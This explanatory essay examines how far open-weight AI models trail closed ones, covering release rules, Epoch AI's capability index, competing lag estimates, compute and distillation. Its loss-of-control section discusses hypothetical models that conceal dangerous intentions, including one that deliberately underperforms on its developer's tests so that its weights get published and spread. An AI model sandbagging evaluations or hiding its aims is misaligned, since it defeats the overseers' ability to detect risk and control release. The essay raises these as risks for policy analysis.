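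Toner's buffer begins earlier than the window in the simple model. It starts when someone can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. If the forecast comes *F* months before *t*, defenders have *L* + *F* months. In the illustrative case where defences need nine months and the lag is four, a forecast five months ahead would make up the shortfall. Better forecasting and modest delays to open releases would both lengthen the buffer. Toner values the existing practice in which open-weight models follow private ones after months or years, and she supports that kind of delay. When she wrote, she thought society had already entered the buffer for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

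Biology is also where relying on the buffer looks riskiest. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case. Software companies such as Mozilla used private access to find and fix flaws in their own products, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Vaccines, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take far longer. They argue that the United States will not be able to build resilience to biological weapons after it has developed the models that make those weapons easier to produce. If *D* is a few weeks for some software but several years for a biological defence, even the one-year lag Epoch reported in 2024 was too short for the biological defence.

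They do not mention Toner but recommend many of the same measures. Their objection most weakens the idea that governments can wait until a closed model demonstrates a danger and then respond. Toner's version is stronger because she would start when the danger is forecast, but this requires politicians to spend heavily on a threat that no model has yet shown. A forecast a few months ahead would also be too late if the work takes years.

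Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, particularly if several threats arrive together. A new technique might also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving defenders no lag in which to prepare. She would still rather make the most of the available time than restrict access. She adds that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want open releases delayed by only a year or two, which is close to her own view.

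### Two rules for releasing a model

A developer persuaded by the lag argument might make it a rule to publish weights only when closed models are already more capable. Another possible rule is to publish weights only if the model stays below the danger threshold even after users remove its safeguards.

Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 100 on some index and open-weight models trail closed ones by 10 points. When the closed frontier is at 80 and the open model is at 70, both rules allow the release. Both still allow it when the closed frontier reaches 105, because the open model is at 95. When the closed frontier reaches 115, the open model is at 105 and is dangerous, but it still trails by 10 points, so only the frontier rule allows its release. A lagging model becomes dangerous once the closed frontier has passed the threshold by more than the gap between them.

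The two rules can also give different results in the other direction. If the closed frontier is at 80 and a developer wants to publish a model that scores 85, the frontier rule forbids it but the threshold rule allows it.

The guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects to holding open models behind closed ones as a precaution. It says OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was less capable than closed frontier models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. The essay describes this approach as an unspoken consensus forming among AI companies, and argues that it would leave everyone dependent on a few firms for the best systems. It proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce.

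Others worry that comparing a new model only with existing ones can justify releasing a dangerous model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this comparison as "a moving target". Every release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases in danger can add up. Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI supports a threshold instead, saying in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

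The frontier rule is easier to apply because a developer can quickly compare benchmark scores, whereas the danger threshold is uncertain and probably differs by type of harm.

Good defences can bring the two rules back into agreement by raising the threshold. If defenders finish their work within the lag, the threshold may have risen from 100 to 120 by the time an open model reaches 105, so the release satisfies both rules. If they finish late, a developer can follow the frontier rule and still publish a dangerous model.

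### Loss of control

The lag argument works best for misuse because it assumes that closed developers can keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Blocking customers does little to prevent harm from an AI system that escapes its developer's control, and that harm could occur before anyone publishes an open-weight equivalent.

The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten applies a version of the argument to this risk, putting the lag at about six months. If closed models are aligned (they reliably act as people intend) and open ones are dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. This argument assumes more than the one about misuse, because closed models must both gain the powerful abilities first and be safe, yet the blogger says in the same post that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

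Unsafe closed models could still give useful warning if people noticed them misbehaving. Developers could study the failure, and governments could stop open releases before models with the same flaw appeared. But people would get no such warning if a model concealed the danger. The blogger expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it was ready to act. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* describes a model that deliberately performs badly on its developer's tests, so the developer publishes the weights and copies spread on their own.

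Pilz and colleagues also warn that defenders may be unable to use advanced models for protection if those models are hard to control. They add that if leading developers slow down to work on safety, less cautious ones can catch up, which shrinks the lag. Even a developer that recognises a model as uncontrollable and never deploys it only delays the problem, since falling costs will let others build something similar.

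Toner excludes loss of control from her argument for the buffer. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* would accept a good deal of misuse for the sake of safety research, but it also sets limits based on capability. It argues that open release will probably become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps enough to make algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. These limits apply however long closed models have had the same capabilities, though they might be relaxed if people had largely solved alignment.

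## How Epoch AI measures the lag

The longer the lag, the more time defenders have. Epoch AI has estimated the lag three times, at about a year in November 2024, three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It used a different method each time, so these figures alone cannot show whether open models are catching up.

Anyone measuring the lag has to choose a measure of capability, a rule for when an open model counts as matching a closed one, and a way to combine many comparisons into a single number. Each choice can change the answer by months.

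### The November 2024 report

Epoch's first report covered hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Its researchers, led by Ben Cottier, compared open and closed models on benchmarks, standardised tests of abilities such as mathematics and logical reasoning. They also compared how much computation developers had used to train the models, Time reported.

Epoch measures the lag on a benchmark as the number of months between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, reports that Epoch found lags of roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Cottier's summary figure of about a year is near the middle of that range.

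In one example from the report, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. The lag could be different on a single test. Epoch AI later published results for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4's June 2023 version answered 33% correctly and Llama 3.1 405B answered 51%, but Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B had already reached 38% in April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4 first came out. Its five-point lead over GPT-4 could be luck, because each score has a standard error of three or four percentage points.

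Measuring the lag in training computation avoids the choice of test, but it gives better evidence of who is paying for the largest training runs than of what their models can do. Llama 3.1 405B had caught up with GPT-4 by this measure too, since Meta used nearly twice the 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. By 2026, however, better algorithms had made the comparison misleading. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just over a quarter of GPT-4's total. Yet Kimi K2.5 is far more capable on Epoch's own index than GPT-4, which is almost three years older.

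### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch based its two later estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score for a model's general capability. A plain average would not work because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. A model tested mostly on easy benchmarks would have a higher average than a stronger model tested mostly on hard ones.

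Epoch instead fits a statistical model that gives every AI model a capability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

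Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and an α of 0.2 (both numbers are invented). A model with a capability of 140 should score about 27%, one at 150 about 73%, and one at 170 over 99%. A model at 180 would also score over 99%, so only a harder benchmark could show which of the last two is better.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that together best reproduce all the known results. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B help show how hard A is relative to C.

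Epoch fixed its arbitrary scoring scale by setting the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% better than one that scores 130, just as 15°C is not 50% warmer than 10°C.

Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, new test results can change the scores of old models. Epoch gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 144.16 in its October 2025 edition and 147.27 in its May 2026 edition. GPT-5 scored 150 in both, so the difference between the two models shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7, although neither model had changed. By the May edition, Epoch had also begun giving each model a single score instead of scoring some models separately for different amounts of reasoning. Subtracting a score in one edition from a score in another can therefore give a meaningless result.

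### October 2025: three months on average

Luke Emberson of Epoch AI began by plotting the ECI of the best closed model and the best open model over time. Each line stays flat until a developer releases a better model, then steps up. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given score is the lag, and the vertical distance on a given date is the score gap.

Emberson measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at every score where both could be drawn, for models released between January 2023 and October 2025. The average distance was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch reported in its headline as "around 3 months". The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

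An open model counted as having caught up with a closed one if the difference between their scores was too small to be statistically significant. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, so Emberson counted it as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months.

In July 2024, a few months after DeepSeek-V2, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Its ECI was about two points below that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, but Epoch treated the two as equal. By that measure, the gap at the frontier was closed for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

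This seems inconsistent with the 2024 report, in which the same Llama model matched GPT-4 16 months after GPT-4's release. That figure is how long people waited for an open equivalent of GPT-4, rather than how far open models were behind the frontier when it arrived. Closed models improved slowly over those 16 months, rising about four points on the ECI, from GPT-4's 126 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. An open model that slightly outperformed GPT-4 was therefore still close to the frontier.

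The first of these is usually the relevant one for the lag argument. If GPT-4 had been dangerous, defenders would have had well over a year to prepare before anyone could download an equally capable model, whatever the score gap was by then. An average lag of three months would have greatly understated the time they had, and it would have overstated the time available for a capability that first appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Llama 3.1 405B matched on the ECI after about a month.

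### May 2026: four months on average

Jack Edwards and Emberson used a different calculation for the next estimate, which covered 1 January to 28 May 2026. As Epoch AI describes it, they went through the period one day at a time:

1. They took the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day.
2. They made many alternative versions of the benchmark data by drawing results from it at random, and recalculated every model's ECI in each version.
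3. They counted an earlier closed leader as matched if the open model scored higher than it in at least 5% of these versions.
4. They found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was one the open model had matched, and counted the days since then.
5. They averaged the daily figures over the whole period.

The random drawing in the second step is a standard technique called bootstrapping. If the data held 1,000 results, each alternative version would also hold 1,000, but some original results would appear more than once and others would be missing. A score that changes a lot from version to version depends on a few results and is less reliable.

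Edwards and Emberson compared the two models within each version, because errors often affect both. A version that happens to leave out several hard tests, for example, may raise the scores of both the open and the closed model. Comparing the open model's score in one version with the closed model's score in another would make the difference between them look more uncertain than it is.

The 5% rule is generous to open models. An open model needs to come out ahead in only 50 of 1,000 versions to count as matching a closed one, so "matched" means that Epoch cannot confidently say the closed model is better. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a strictly higher ECI, the average lag rose from four months to six.

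Both figures are defensible, but for different purposes. Someone planning defences has reason to use four months, because an open model may already match the closed one by then. Someone claiming that open models have caught up with a particular closed model should meet the stricter test. Another drawback of the 5% rule is that poor data tends to shorten the measured lag. If a model has few benchmark results, its score varies more between versions, so it more often beats a better model by chance.

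Switching from averaging across scores to averaging across days can matter as much as the 5% rule. Suppose open and closed models both start at 100. A closed model then reaches 101, and no model beats that for a year. On the last day of that year, an open model reaches 101 and a closed model reaches 110. An open model reaches 110 one month later.

Averaging across scores, as Epoch AI did in October 2025, gives a lag of 2.1 months, because open models took 12 months to gain the first point but only one month to match each of the next nine. Averaging across days, as it did in May 2026, gives about 5.6 months, because open models spent most of the period short of a score of 101 while their lag grew. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as "widening slightly" since October, but the two methods give different lags for the same history, so a change from three months to four could come from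 the method alone.

### Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, with open weights, on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.60 in Epoch AI's May table, slightly above the 150.00 of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.45. Closed models therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level with Gemini 3 Pro, five months before Kimi K2.6 came out.

That lag assumes an open model must score higher than a closed model to match it. Under the 5% rule the lag could be shorter, because Kimi K2.6 might count as matching closed models that score slightly higher. The table shows the lag on Kimi K2.6's release day for each closed leader that could be the first it failed to match.

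| First closed leader not matched | ECI | Release date | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

The scores in the first and last rows differ by less than two and a half points, but the lag in the last row is half as long. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, which covers every score in the table. Comparisons within each version of the data are more precise than the separate ranges suggest, so the wide range does not mean that Kimi K2.6 matched all three models. But it does show why a small change in the matching rule can move the lag by months.

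The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 28 May, when Epoch's analysis ended, Kimi K2.6 was just over six months behind on the stricter test. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, scores 148.22, a level closed models first passed with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It was therefore less than six months behind when it came out in late January, but more than eight months behind by the day before Kimi K2.6's release.

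Measuring the lag only on release days misses how much it grows between releases. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots how many months earlier a closed model had reached the ECI of each leading open model. This is a good way to compare open releases. But attackers who rely on open models can use only those already released, so between releases the lag measured daily is a better guide to how far behind the frontier these attackers are.

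### The lag and the score gap

Epoch AI also subtracted the best open score from the best closed score on each day between January and May 2026, and found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. A score gap is simpler to calculate than a lag because it doesn't require a rule for when one model has matched another.

The gap in points and the lag in time respond to different events. When Kimi K2.5 came out, it was 6.0 points behind the best closed model, GPT-5.2 Pro. Over the next 37 days, a run of closed releases ending with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March widened the gap to 9.5 points, but Kimi K2.5's lag on the stricter test grew only by those 37 days. On 23 April, GPT-5.5 Pro took a 7.75-point lead over Kimi K2.6. That gap stayed the same for the remaining five weeks of Epoch's analysis, while the lag kept growing.

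Epoch has estimated that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals about 6.4 months of progress (8 ÷ 15 × 12). The confidence interval converts to a range of 5.6 to 8.8 months. The 6.4-month estimate is close to the six months that Epoch found by requiring a higher score, which suggests that the 5% rule accounts for most of the difference between 6.4 months and the headline figure of four.

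The conversion is rough because the frontier does not advance steadily, so gaps of almost the same size can correspond to very different amounts of time. For scale, Epoch AI compared the 8-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In October, it had compared the 7-point gap it measured then with the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart.

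Score gaps on single benchmarks are even harder to interpret. In early 2025 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 led Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. The larger gap in mathematics does not necessarily mean a longer lag. If closed models had recently improved suddenly in mathematics, 29 points could be a few months' progress, while 20 points of slower progress in science could take a year or more.

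A score gap measures how much ability users give up by choosing an open model today. It is less useful to someone planning defences, who needs to know when an open model will be able to do what a closed model already can.

### What the scores leave out

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its May estimate may understate the real gap. The first is that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. Epoch considers it plausible that open developers work harder to raise their scores on public tests, which can make a model look more capable than it is. If so, an index that relies on public results will overrate open models and understate the lag.

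The second is that closed developers do not always release their best models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results. Epoch's table includes one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but lists no ECI score for it.

If a dangerous capability appears in one of these unreleased models, defenders have more time than Epoch's figure suggests, provided the company tells them.

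Missing scores can also make the gap look too large. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that its estimate of the current gap was probably too high, because several of the newest open models did not yet have enough results to be scored. It expected two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, to be better than DeepSeek-R1, then the strongest open model with a score.

By the May edition, gpt-oss-120b had a score, slightly below DeepSeek-R1's. But the warning was right about open models in general. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025 and also unscored that October, now scored almost four points above DeepSeek-R1. The May edition's table similarly has no ECI for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out on 24 April 2026. If that model is better than Kimi K2.6, the true lag in the last weeks of Epoch's analysis was shorter than Epoch calculated.

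The estimates also describe only the best open models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag somewhat further behind in practice.

An average across many benchmarks can hide a longer or shorter lag in a particular skill. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Time in 2024 that "capabilities" had no agreed definition, and that open models adapted for a specific task may outperform closed ones at it. Epoch has since found some lags longer than its general average. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. They trailed by six to seven months on Epoch's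 separate index of cyber capability.

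## Whether the lag is shrinking, and what sets its length

People often claim that open models are rapidly catching up. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East in 2026 that closed developers' "moat is shrinking". Epoch AI's first two estimates seem to support this, putting the lag at about a year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025.

The periods behind those figures overlap, so the figures do not show that the lag fell by nine months in a year. The three-month figure is an average for January 2023 to October 2025, and 24 of those 34 months are in 2023 and 2024, for which the earlier report found a lag of about a year. If the lag had been 12 months throughout those two years, the average for the whole period would be about eight and a half months, even if open models had had no lag at all from 1 January 2025. This is only a rough check,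 because Epoch averaged over scores instead of months, but it suggests that the two reports measured different things.

### One method over several years

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) measured the lag with a single method over the whole period, which makes a trend easier to see. He used the Intelligence Index, a general score that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from about ten benchmarks. For each date, he worked out how much earlier the best closed model had reached the score of the best open one. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through his results reached zero on 3 December 2026.

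Dborin did not take that forecast seriously. When he repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag barely changed over time, staying at just under five months.

On the day Dborin's line reached zero, Raschka (2026) published new figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The figures use a different Artificial Analysis index, which scores models from different years on a common scale, so they don't test Dborin's line exactly, but they show that the lag had not disappeared.

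Raschka also measured the lag on the day each model's weights came out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. These lags show no clear trend.

### Private and public benchmarks

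Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers train towards public benchmarks more than closed developers do, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. One way to check is to compare results on public and private benchmarks.

WeirdML is a private benchmark in which models write code to solve 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, published by its creators in 2025, reports results for most of the important models since GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI then released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later but did not match it on these tasks, and after 11 months no open model had. The team tentatively concluded that the lag was not shrinking, but cautioned that they had very little data.

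In 2026 the same team extended the comparison to 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they counted the months from when the first closed model crossed it to when the first open model did, which gave them about 110 lags. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

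The team dated each lag to the release of the open model. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the team recorded a lag of 4.3 months for January 2025. Dating lags to the closed model's release instead would make the most recent ones look too short, because thresholds that open models have yet to cross would not count. If closed models crossed ten new thresholds in March and open models had crossed three of them by June, only those three would count, and every lag recorded for March would be three months or less. The drawback of the team's choice is that their latest figure measures only how long open models took to reach their current level. Defenders cannot use it to predict how long open models will take to match today's closed ones.

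Several things could make the private lag look longer than it is. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky score. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and those versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI has also had some access to FrontierMath, a nominally private set of mathematics problems. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so someone had to judge whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold first. The team left most of those judgements to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled Claude only to include more data.

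The private and public results follow the same trend, which is reassuring because they share no benchmarks. But they largely cover the same models, so one unusually good open release, such as DeepSeek-R1, would produce a dip in both.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a similar split using other organisations' data. Open models were four months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and up to eight months behind on tests by METR, a non-profit. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. The report suggested that either developers trailing the frontier train more heavily towards popular benchmarks, or open models struggle more with long tasks. METR's tasks are both long and private, so the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

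The institute's summary mentions only that the gap had narrowed over two years. According to the body of the report, the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and its direction after that depended on the tests used.

Training towards public tests probably explains only part of open models' benchmark results. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks the leading Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to this alone. Open models are very far behind on a few unusual tests, including WeirdML, and unexpectedly strong on many others. In his experience, they are less robust than closed models in everyday use, especially in long sessions.

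In November 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that developers could not train on most of the test. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported this change, and also said the gap had "narrowed again this week" because Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Some of that difference comes from the new tests and some from improvements in closed models.

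### SemiAnalysis's three eras

SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the AI and chip industries, reached a different conclusion in August 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can compare models over several years, because developers master each set and move on. They divided the period since 2022 into three eras, in which developers concentrated first on larger models, then on reasoning, and then on agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. They chose separate benchmarks for each era, scaled the results so that the era's best model scored 100, and averaged them. They then measured how long an open model took to match the first leading closed model of the era.

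Each catch-up took about half as long as the one before. In the first era, Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close the gap until Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

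This is the best evidence that open developers have become faster at copying a new kind of model. However, it comes from only three comparisons, and the third depends on which closed model is chosen to start the era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable agent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks later and scored higher on their tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the second era to the third.

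Open models can also match the first closed model of an era more easily than they can match the current frontier. Kimi K2.6 scores above Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, but at its release it was about six points behind the best closed model.

Cloutier and colleagues say the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer jumps ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and catch up. If so, comparing the start of one cycle with the end of another could show almost any trend. The low point that the WeirdML team found in January 2025 may have been the end of a catch-up, and the growth since then may reflect the jump to agents.

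### What the estimates agree on

The table compares the main estimates. The direction is the one each analysis supports for its own period.

| Source | Period | Measure | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | To November 2024 | Separate benchmarks | About a year | No trend given |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, averaged over scores | About 3 months | Single average |
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | June 2023 to mid-2025 | WeirdML | Over a year for GPT-4; o1 unmatched after 11 months | Not shrinking |
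| UK AI Security Institute | To autumn 2025 | Artificial Analysis index; METR tasks | 4 months; up to 8 months | Shrinking to January 2025, then unclear |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | 4 months; 6 on a stricter rule | Slightly longer, but by a new method |
| WeirdML team's larger study | 2023 to 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months private; 4–6 public | Growing since January 2025 |
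| Dborin | To June 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Just under 5 months | Flat |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 2022 to August 2026 | Different benchmarks in each era | 8.5 months, then 4.8 | Shrinking |
| Raschka | May 2024 to December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2–6 months at release | No clear direction |

Some conclusions don't depend on the method. Open models have remained behind closed ones, usually by months. They took more than a year to match GPT-4, and most later lags have been shorter. The lag is also usually longer on private or unusual tests than on popular public ones. None of these estimates establishes that the lag has kept shrinking since January 2025, and a few suggest it has grown.

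How long open models took to match OpenAI's first reasoning models depends on the test. Raschka's index gives 130 days, the benchmarks chosen by Cloutier and colleagues give 8.5 months, and WeirdML gives more than 11 months. That range is wider than any change in the lag since 2025 that these analysts report. A defender therefore needs an estimate for the specific ability they are worried about. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* provides one for hacking.

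A single release can also change the lag abruptly, because only the best open model counts. On 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. If Moonshot had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro a month earlier, Ergo would have been the most capable of the open models he names, and the lag would have been almost six months instead of three. A strong release also often crosses several thresholds at once, so a study like the WeirdML team's records a lag for each, all with the same date. Journalists tend to write about the gap when an open model comes out, which is when it is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by the time Raschka wrote.

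### Why followers need less compute

Most open developers have far less compute than the leading closed ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Open developers keep up as well as they do because copying a capability takes much less compute than reaching it first.

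MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the author identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Depending on how the results are combined, the compute needed falls 60-fold or 16-fold each year. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200. The best-known earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year, but it covered only the first and largest stage of training.

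A simple formula connects this to the lag. Suppose an open developer has 1/*G* of a closed developer's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The open developer can afford the capability after

12 × log *G* ÷ log *g* months.

This assumes that its budget stays the same and that it publishes immediately. The table shows the results for tenfold and thirtyfold differences in compute.

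| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold difference | Thirtyfold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 37 months |
| 20 times | 9 months | 14 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 10 months |

The lags measured since 2025 fit the faster rates much better than the threefold one. MIRI also compared two of Alibaba's models. The newer one came seven and a half months later and outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute.

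The lag might stay about the same for years. Under the formula, the open developer stays the same number of months behind as long as the difference in compute and the rate of improvement both hold steady, even if the frontier advances quickly. Epoch AI describes open models' progress as "a constant-ish lag" and tentatively attributes it to a compute gap that has not changed much.

These numbers are rough. MIRI's method picks out the most efficient models, so one mistaken estimate of compute can distort the trend. It also counts training aimed at the benchmarks as progress and leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering. In a separate essay, Epoch AI agrees that the requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

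The difference in compute could soon widen. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the American government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases as a result. Leading developers may also pull ahead by using their best models to speed up their research, since they can run more copies of them.

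### Distillation and borrowed methods

Costs fall partly because ideas spread. Researchers change jobs, talk to each other and work out how a rival's model was built. Academics nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although they knew only the outline of its design. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. But closed developers can copy open ones too, and more easily, because open developers publish so much. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared ideas alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

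Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, helps followers more than leaders. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, that would be about 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion to pass much of R1's ability on to smaller models.

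The smaller models kept more of R1's ability in mathematics than in science. R1 scored 97.3% on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5% on GPQA, the science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science, where guessing would get 25%.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training for broad ability several times more efficient, which is enough to narrow a tenfold difference in compute but not to close it. The savings can be much larger when a developer wants only one narrow skill. A person planning an attack may need only one dangerous ability, and that ability could reach open models sooner than the general lag suggests. MIRI's rates already include the effects of distillation, so subtracting them again from the lags in the table above would count them twice.

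If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, closed developers can lengthen the lag by making their models harder to distil. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to train on. Tom's Hardware cites a report that this has become a problem for DeepSeek, and estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. It gives no method for the forecast, which came shortly after Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model only 64 days old.

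Lambert thinks people overrate distillation. Developers now train models largely by trial and error in simulated environments, such as a coding project with an automatic check on whether the result works. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. They could still do so if distillation were blocked. Lambert expects open developers to struggle more as leading developers turn to law, accounting and healthcare, where much less of the training material is public than in programming.

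### Who publishes their weights

A company that could match the frontier shortens the lag only if it publishes its weights, and companies often change their minds about doing so. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026. Alibaba has published most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and Qwen 4 is also closed. Baidu moved toward open release by publishing ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success with R1.

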